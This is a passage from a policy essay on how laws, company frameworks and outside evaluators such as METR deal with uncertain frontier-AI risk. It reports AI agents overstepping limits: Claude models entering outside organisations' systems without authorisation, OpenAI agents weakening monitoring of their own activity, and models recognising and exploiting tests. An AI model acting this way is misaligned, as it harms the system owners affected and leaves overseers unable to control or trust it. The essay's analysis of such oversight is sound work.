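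Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, so opponents of a law can quote their warning about acting too early, and supporters can quote their warning about waiting too long. But waiting makes sense only if the evidence improves. The same report finds that models increasingly recognise tests, as Kokotajlo warned, and exploit loopholes in them, so a legislature that waits two years may have many more test results but less reason to trust them.

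The experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 tried to resolve the dilemma by broadening what counts as evidence. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues write that policy can rest on predictions as well as observed harm, including predictions drawn from simulations, comparisons with other industries, and adversarial testing, in which evaluators attack a system to find its faults. They think the science of testing AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on randomised trials, as is often possible in medicine. Legislators who accept simulations will have enough evidence sooner but will face more disputes about it, because a simulation depends on assumptions that its author chooses.

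Bommasani and colleagues apply the worry about entrenchment to delay as well. They use the history of the internet to argue that early choices about a technology's design and governance can persist, so delay can entrench whatever developers happened to build. Under their motto, "trust but verify," developers publish information about their systems, outsiders check it, and a reporting system records accidents after release. The motto doesn't cover cases where verification gives no clear answer, and the legal designs governments have tried differ mainly in how they handle those cases.

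### Watching and waiting

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published its advice to the president on models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict such models or that it never should. It recommended no restrictions for now, but advised officials to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it against thresholds they had yet to set, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

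The NTIA proposed to wait for more evidence before restricting open models. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions, but the NTIA gave the government the job of looking for the proof, which many people who ask for more evidence don't do. Its doubt also seems sincere, because it applied to both sides. The weakness of the proposal is that developers would go on publishing in the meantime, and any dangerous model they released before the evidence arrived would stay in circulation. The agency answered that officials should look at the risk open models add to what already exists, and that these models help researchers and smaller companies. Competition was therefore one of its stated reasons.

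A policy of monitoring also depends on the government continuing to monitor. Less than six months after the report was published, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it. A more recent House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, applies the same idea to a different danger. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help in developing tools to pace AI development deliberately. Tracking is a sensible step towards that, but it will settle little unless officials decide beforehand how to respond to different results.

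### Making developers disclose what they know

State legislators mostly chose disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously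 injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers nobody has thought of, which were the ones that worried Collman and colleagues.

SB 53 does not require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so they can release one whose safety is in doubt. The attorney general can win a penalty without proving that the model is dangerous. It is enough to prove something much easier, such as that the company broke its own framework, failed to report an incident or misled the public. The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can therefore publish the words "we could not rule this out", release the model anyway and still comply, provided its framework allows the release.

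California's law treats honest ignorance fairly and makes false confidence risky. It also rewards companies for writing vague frameworks, because vague promises are hard to break. Much will depend on how officials carry out the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance around the world.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. She publicly justified the changes as creating a common standard between the two states. She didn't argue that the evidence of danger had weakened, and technology companies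 had opposed the stricter version, so cost and politics explain the change better than uncertainty does.

The ban might have been hard to enforce, because New York would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable when nobody could measure it. But before each release, developers would have had to consider whether they could defend their decision in court. Under the amended law, they mainly have to check that they followed their own document.

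### A safety margin for doubt

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign the Code to add a safety margin when they compare each risk with the tiers they have defined. The margin must reflect three kinds of uncertainty: the model may gain abilities after the assessment, the tests may have missed abilities it already has, and people may get round the safeguards. A signatory "will only proceed" if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and if necessary keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

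Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on a virology test would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Users have raised the scores of its earlier models by up to 15 points through better prompting. If the developer allows a 15-point margin for this, it needs the stronger safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more. A model that scores 50% would need them, even though nobody has shown that it can reach 60%.

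The margin also changes the developer's incentives. Under a rule-in standard, weak tests help the developer, because a danger that the tests miss creates no duty. Under the Code, weak tests should mean a wider margin, which the developer can narrow by testing better. If it could show that better prompting adds only five points, a model that scored 50% would stay below the threshold. The Code comes closer than any of the American state laws to putting the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who is best placed to reduce it.

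The drawback is that the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the developer proposes the number. The developer formally bears the burden of proof, but it is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden. Anthropic once had a buffer of this kind and then admitted that it could not confidently predict the right size. A company under commercial pressure can choose five points where a cautious one would choose 20, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would need good evidence of its own to object.

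Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the AI Act, a company that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and has to persuade the AI Office that its own way of doing so is adequate. Uncertainty seems to have been a real reason for this design. The Code's preamble refers to the precautionary principle for risks that the available science can't yet assess completely, and the Code makes that principle a duty by requiring a safety margin.

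### Three bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from a Washington think tank, finds signs of a consensus that developers should implement and publish frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation for fear of overregulation. In 2026, much of the argument in Congress was about whether states could keep making their own rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought this clause made the bill do more harm than good. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override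 state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A federal override matters when evidence is uncertain because it lets Congress stop all fifty states from acting on evidence that Congress doubts. If states can legislate, a cautious state can act on weaker evidence than Congress would accept, and the others can see what the law costs and whether it helps. Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules, but it concerns cost and would be the same if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI was.

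By December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they treat uncertainty differently. "Implied" again marks what follows from a bill's structure.

| Bill | Who examines the model | What happens if its safety is in doubt |
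|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The model stays off the market, because release requires approval (implied) |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company, before it uses the model even internally | The government's safety standards decide, and the Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Release goes ahead unless the government steps in, since there are no binding federal safety standards (implied) |

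Supporters of the FRONTIER bill use the difficulty of measuring AI to argue for regulation by independent verifiers. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, says that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so fixed rules won't work but a competitive market of independent verifiers will. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing these verifiers to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say how much testing would be enough to call a system safe.

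These are good reasons not to write today's tests into a statute, but they leave unclear how a verifier could judge a framework adequate before anyone has invented the tests needed to do so. In a competitive market, a developer can also choose whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Freedman answers that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. That may work for frequent, moderate harms, but a verifier could approve inadequate frameworks for years before a rare catastrophe exposed the mistake.

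The July version of FRONTIER put the burden of proof on the government in an emergency. A developer ordered to stop could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes. It is reasonable to make the government justify orders backed by such penalties, since an official could use them to punish a company he dislikes. But these orders were also the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so if officials couldn't tell whether a catastrophe was imminent, the model would stay in use.

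The definition of risk in that version matters as much as the burden. Like California's law, the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) covers a "foreseeable and material risk" and excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". This makes marginal risk the legal test. The information must be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's, which would remove part of the ratchet in the companies' frameworks. The dispute would then be about what counts as "substantially similar". A model that collects facts from forty published papers and corrects a novice's mistakes has arguably revealed nothing new, but it may still be what makes an attack possible.

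SAFE AI is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, saying that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. This is Russell's 2023 argument in milder words. It puts the burden of proof on developers, but it is much easier for them to show that they have worked carefully than to show that a model is safe. The emergency power Jacobs describes applies to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so the government presumably has to show that the danger exists before using it.

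Under SAFE AI, CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the rate of growth could work even if nobody can predict what faster systems would do, because it would give evaluators time to find out. It would still require a way to measure growth in capabilities, which Anthropic has struggled to find for its own threshold.

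Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028, less than six months before the date by which Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that companies will have automated AI research. If Kokotajlo is roughly right, the disclosure duties should start much sooner. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, but companies already publish much of what those duties would cover.

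The sponsors of these bills say little about uncertainty. Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", which has already happened. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, the senator behind MONITOR, calls himself "far from an expert" but writes of "harbingers" and says Congress cannot repeat its failure on social media. His office later described MONITOR as "commonsense regulations" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In November, Senator Brian Schatz said that leaving AI legislation until the next year was "absolutely indefensible" when "the risks are imminent and the alarm is nearly universal" (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

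The same article reports that people inside the companies were not equally alarmed. Some thought control was a technical problem they could fix, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Politicians have a motive to play down such disagreement if they want action and to emphasize it if they want delay. Schatz also risked little by making his demand while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January 2027, and what they pass then will be better evidence of how urgent they think the matter is.

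### Postponement and self-policing

The European Union has meanwhile postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in products such as medical devices. The duties for the first group were to start in August 2026, and for the second in August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

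The European Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. This argument relied on uncertainty about how companies could prove compliance, not on doubt that biased hiring systems do harm. It resembles Lofgren's objection to holding developers liable before anyone had written the tests. It is a good reason for a short delay, as long as someone is finishing the standards.

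The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. The law as adopted sets fixed dates instead, which businesses can plan around, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards arrive early. The Commission also presented the amendment as part of a programme to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. It stated these aims openly, so it was hardly using uncertainty to hide them, though the missing standards made them much easier to defend. The amendment left the AI Act's main duties for the most capable general-purpose models on their original schedule, including duties that the Code of Practice helps companies meet.

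In Washington, opponents of regulating AI companies have often dismissed the danger, as Trump did when he called it a "hoax", rather than arguing that it was uncertain. Bullock writes that the administration spent months dismissing national security concerns and trying to override state safety laws, but that what officials said and did changed remarkably after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Officials who had been waiting for evidence should have responded this way when it came, but these officials had not said beforehand that such evidence would change their minds, and Trump continued to resist new safety rules.

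On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and its only reference to law is a remark that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures.

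This is a respectable list of controls, and the point about hacking responds to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. But nothing in the accord's four layers keeps a model off the market while an auditor is unsure. The auditor reports on whether a company's controls are working, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, and the committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

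Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei called the accord only "a start". The wording allows both readings. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. His main reason for light regulation was therefore economic ambition, and he didn't present it as uncertainty about the risks.

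By December, the administration's practice had become stricter than this language. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If that is right, developers already need the US government's approval before a release, even though the president calls the fears a hoax. Informal approval has an important disadvantage compared with statutory approval, because neither the public nor rival companies can see what a developer had to prove.

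### China's warnings

American opponents of strict rules often say that China would race ahead, but on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Later that month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

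These statements don't yet put a duty on any developer or specify how much evidence would justify one. But China already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before they launch. The developer bears the burden, though the rules are largely meant to keep politically unwelcome content from the public. A government used to approving AI products could fairly easily extend the practice to catastrophic risks.

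The essay may reflect real concern among Chinese officials, though that is hard to tell from outside, and it would also serve China's interests if it persuaded Americans to slow down while they are ahead. Still, it weakens the confident claim that China would simply carry on, which Speaker Johnson used to rule out a moratorium. American officials are uncertain about China's intentions as well as about AI. They could learn more about those intentions by proposing specific limits that both countries could check and seeing how China responds.

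## Who holds the missing evidence

Most of the evidence has to come from the developers, whether a government waits for it or requires it. When a company says that nobody knows how dangerous its models are, that may be true of everyone, true only of people outside the company, or true only because nobody has tried to find out.

Some of the uncertainty is shared by everyone, including AI companies. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become able to overpower states. But Anthropic can estimate from its own records how fast its research is speeding up, and outsiders mostly can't. And for about seven months in 2026, nobody knew that one of Anthropic's models had got into an outside organisation's computer system without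 permission, although the company had the transcript.

Only research can reduce the uncertainty about future systems. A disclosure rule can make a company reveal what it already knows, but not the results of a test it never ran or the contents of a transcript it never read.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why a firm may find it hard to hide bad news. Suppose everyone knows that a firm has tested its product. The firm can keep the result secret but can't fake it. Results run from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (perfectly safe), and every value is equally likely.

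If all firms stayed silent, buyers would assume an average result of 0.5. Any firm with a better result would gain by publishing it. Buyers would then infer that the silent firms were all below 0.5 and rate them at 0.25, so firms above 0.25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst firm had no reason to publish. If the theory held for AI, regulators would hardly need disclosure laws, because buyers would treat a developer's silence as a sign of bad results.

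Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can hide bad results if some other firms have no results to publish. Buyers can't tell these two kinds of firm apart, so they can't assume the worst about every firm that stays silent.

Let p be the share of firms that are informed. Buyers rate a silent firm at the average for all silent firms, and an informed firm publishes only if its result is better than that. The cutoff, t, is therefore equal to the average result among silent firms:

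t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

The uninformed firms average ½, and the informed firms below the cutoff t average t/2. The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), where p is the share of firms that are informed. If half of firms are informed, the informed firms with results below 0.41 stay silent. If 90% are informed, the cutoff falls to 0.24.

| Share of firms informed | Cutoff for staying silent | Firms hiding a bad result, per 100 firms | Share of silent firms that are hiding one |
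|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

Mandatory testing makes it harder for a firm to hide a bad result by claiming ignorance. A firm with a result of 0.3 can pass for an uninformed one when half of firms are informed, but it does better to publish when 90% are. If the law makes every firm run the test, and everyone knows that it does, a firm can no longer credibly say "we do not know", and bad results come out even without a duty to publish them.

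When testing raises the share of informed firms from 50% to 75%, more firms hide bad results, because some that used to be ignorant now have bad results to hide. The number falls sharply only when nearly every firm is informed. A testing rule that covers only the companies willing to sign a code may therefore leave about as much bad news hidden as before, although buyers will have better reason to suspect it.

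AI developers can also withhold evidence in ways that these models leave out. A developer runs hundreds of tests on a model, and outsiders who don't know which tests exist won't notice that one is missing. For example, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR (2026) published its assessment of the model that September. A company can publish only true results and still choose the flattering ones, the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues complained about. Publishing may also give away trade secrets. If a safe developer sometimes stays silent for that reason, a less safe one can give the same explanation.

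The theory also requires that companies lose something by staying silent. Car buyers may avoid a model with no crash rating, but most people who use a chatbot never read a risk report, and the people a catastrophe would harm may not be customers. The theory works better for regulators, insurers and large business clients, who can refuse to deal with a company that won't answer.

### Choosing not to know

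In Dye's model, firms that lack information lack it by chance. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses "strategic ignorance" for cases in which people cultivate or exploit unknowns, often to avoid responsibility. They don't have to lie, since they can arrange not to receive a report or never commission one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the system of governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious safety problems persisted while everyone formally followed procedures.

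Legal liability can make it profitable for a developer not to know whether its model is defective. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a defect that would cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the defect, which the developer could then repair for $50 million. On average, testing and repair cost $6 million ($1 million plus 10% of $50 million) and prevent $10 million of harm, so the developer ought to test.

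But suppose that victims win one time in five against a company that didn't know about a defect, and four times in five if its files show that it knew. A developer that doesn't test then expects to pay only $2 million in damages (10% × 20% × $100 million). If it tests and finds the defect, it has to pay for the repair or face expected damages of $80 million. Not testing is $4 million cheaper, and the developer can truthfully tell the court that it didn't know about the defect.

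The usual reply is that negligence law also covers what a company *should* have known. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The crew would have heard a storm warning on a receiver, so the court in effect punished the owner for failing to find something out. In 1973 another American court held asbestos manufacturers to an expert's knowledge and said they had a duty to test their products.

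In the example above, testing would be the better choice for the developer if courts ruled against untested products more than 60% of the time. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards, such as the US government's risk management framework for AI, could help courts decide what a reasonable developer would have done. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a nuclear operator can reduce its liability by keeping good records of how it manages risk. A developer that tests its products, fixes the problems it finds and records this work may therefore be safer in court than one with no records.

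This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary harms. It is weaker for AI catastrophes, because a victim would have to show that a reasonable test existed and would have found the danger, which is hard when experts dispute what the tests mean. A victim also can't collect more than the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5% of it. The United States capped the nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents at the maximum insurance available, but as Kierans and colleagues note, a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm.

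Disclosure laws can add to the problem if they require companies to publish what they find but don't require them to search for problems. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from the day they discover it. A company that searches its records thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't, and so will look more dangerous.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

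A company can hold evidence in its records without knowing it, as Anthropic did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the open internet.

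Anthropic disclosed three of these cases in July, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So the transcript already existed in February, when Anthropic released that model and published its sabotage report, but nobody weighed it. It would have been weak evidence of bad intentions, since Claude had reason to think nothing was real, but it was evidence about how well Anthropic controlled its tests.

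The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four, though that result depends on how well one AI system recognises misconduct by another. Anthropic ran the wider search only after an outsider's request had turned up the missing transcripts, which suggests that evaluators can be useful even before they begin an evaluation.

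OpenAI's disclosures came in stages too. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In one case, a government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its systems in June. Later in October, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which agents weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

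A delay of several months doesn't show that a company was hiding something, since it may have been searching old logs, as Anthropic was, or fixing a flaw before describing it in public. OpenAI also deserves some credit for publishing so many embarrassing cases, because treating every disclosure as a scandal would teach companies to disclose less. But people whose systems an agent has entered need to know quickly, even when the agent's motives are hard to interpret. Legislators also debated AI that summer without evidence that OpenAI could have found in its own records.

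### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can help distinguish what nobody knows from what a company hasn't disclosed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It covered models up to mid-July, including one that Anthropic used only internally. METR had agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. The absence of such reports is weak evidence about a model that only its developer has used.

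Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training models to have the right goals. METR therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with most of its case, which included arguments that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that the safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

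A finding that Anthropic's models are too weak to do much damage gives no reassurance about stronger models, which Anthropic was training at the time. If Anthropic had shown that its models had safe goals, that might have given some reassurance about their successors.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A report of low risk should barely change anyone's mind if the company would probably have reported the same when the risk was high. Anthropic had been candid about some possible weaknesses, such as that models might recognise tests more often, or have stronger covert abilities, than it believed, but disclosing them did not make its methods better at detecting the danger.

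Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of everything Anthropic had published would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

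In November METR published two further assessments, based on much more extensive access. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such a doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it were plausibly due in large part to automation.

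Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

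In this case, Anthropic withheld its own uncertainty from the public. Its public sentence may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it made a near tie sound like a clear result on a question that decided whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. Companies get more attention for saying "we do not know" when it suits them, but omitting doubt can be just as convenient. Anthropic did show METR the private version, which a company determined to mislead would probably not have done.

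METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic was better placed than anyone to notice such an acceleration, and METR helped bring the possibility to public attention.

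### Good reasons for secrecy

Developers can't simply publish everything. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would help someone make one, and a detailed description of how an agent got past a monitor could help an attacker do it again. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could be useful to malicious people and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

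Safety and competitive reasons for withholding evidence can be hard to separate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a sincere reason not to publish a method for speeding it up. The redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, and people who haven't seen the material can't tell which purpose mattered more.

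Anthropic's secrecy accounted for only some of the uncertainty about the rate of acceleration. METR didn't think the hidden material would settle everything. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing it all would have let more people join the debate, but they might well have gone on disagreeing.

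### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic responds to the conflict between secrecy and accountability by letting outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators, and in October Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

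These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 that September. For that assessment, METR relied mostly on scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview that Anthropic provided, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Under the new arrangement, METR may say whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

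In terms of Dye's model, that right to report a redaction is valuable because readers learn that the evidence exists, so Anthropic can no longer let them assume that a gap in a report is something nobody has studied. A reported redaction doesn't show whether the missing evidence is good or bad news, but METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk, which gave readers at least a rough idea.

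More access has so far come with more secrecy. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November METR was reporting that most of the best evidence was missing. The two reports covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that evaluators with more access will see more of what a company wants to keep secret.

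Before the evaluators moved in, SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought that if the people dealing with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, the whole organisation would probably have to step aside.

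METR's later conduct weakens the charge that it is too friendly. It publicly called Anthropic's case inadequate and said the company might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said it had not crossed. A METR exercise at OpenAI also uncovered several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But the objection about authority still stands, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, can only publish, and only as long as Anthropic gives it access. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient in doubtful cases, even unknowingly.

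Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others. Several evaluators would be harder to influence than one, provided Anthropic doesn't favour whichever is easiest to please.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. In her view, the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. An auditor who only checks a company's claims will miss whatever the company never investigated.

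Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then learn which safety methods work, which they find hard to share privately. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from speed, could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators did a good job, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring lenient ones. She thinks METR came close to this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident and published its methods, but not its prompts or code. After the November redactions, readers had to take much more of METR's judgement on trust.

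## How to tell strategic from sincere uncertainty

Even someone with full access to a company's files could not tell why its executives say what they say. But people who are honestly unsure tend to behave differently over time from people who merely find doubt useful, and outsiders can observe some of the differences. The table lists six tests based on these differences. Honest speakers can fail any of them, so the table also gives a possible innocent explanation for each failure.

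| Test | What counts against the speaker | How an honest speaker could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker hold claims of benefit and harm to the same standard? | Demanding proof of harm while taking benefits for granted | The benefits have already appeared and the harms have not |
| Does the speaker tell regulators, investors and customers the same thing? | Calling a danger grave to one audience and remote to another | The audiences asked different questions, or the law shapes the wording |
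| Does the speaker name evidence that would change its mind? | Asking for "more evidence" without saying what kind | The danger is so new that nobody knows what a warning would look like |
| Does the speaker move when that evidence arrives? | Finding a new reason for the old position | The evidence has a real flaw, or the speaker had already allowed for it |
| Does the speaker support ways of getting evidence? | Opposing tests, disclosure or research | The proposed test would spread dangerous information, or teach too little for its cost |
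| Does the speaker accept a cost? | Only ever reaching conclusions that pay | The truth happens to be profitable, as it is for a vaccine maker who recommends vaccination |

A strategic speaker can pass some of these tests too, for example by naming evidence that will never arrive.

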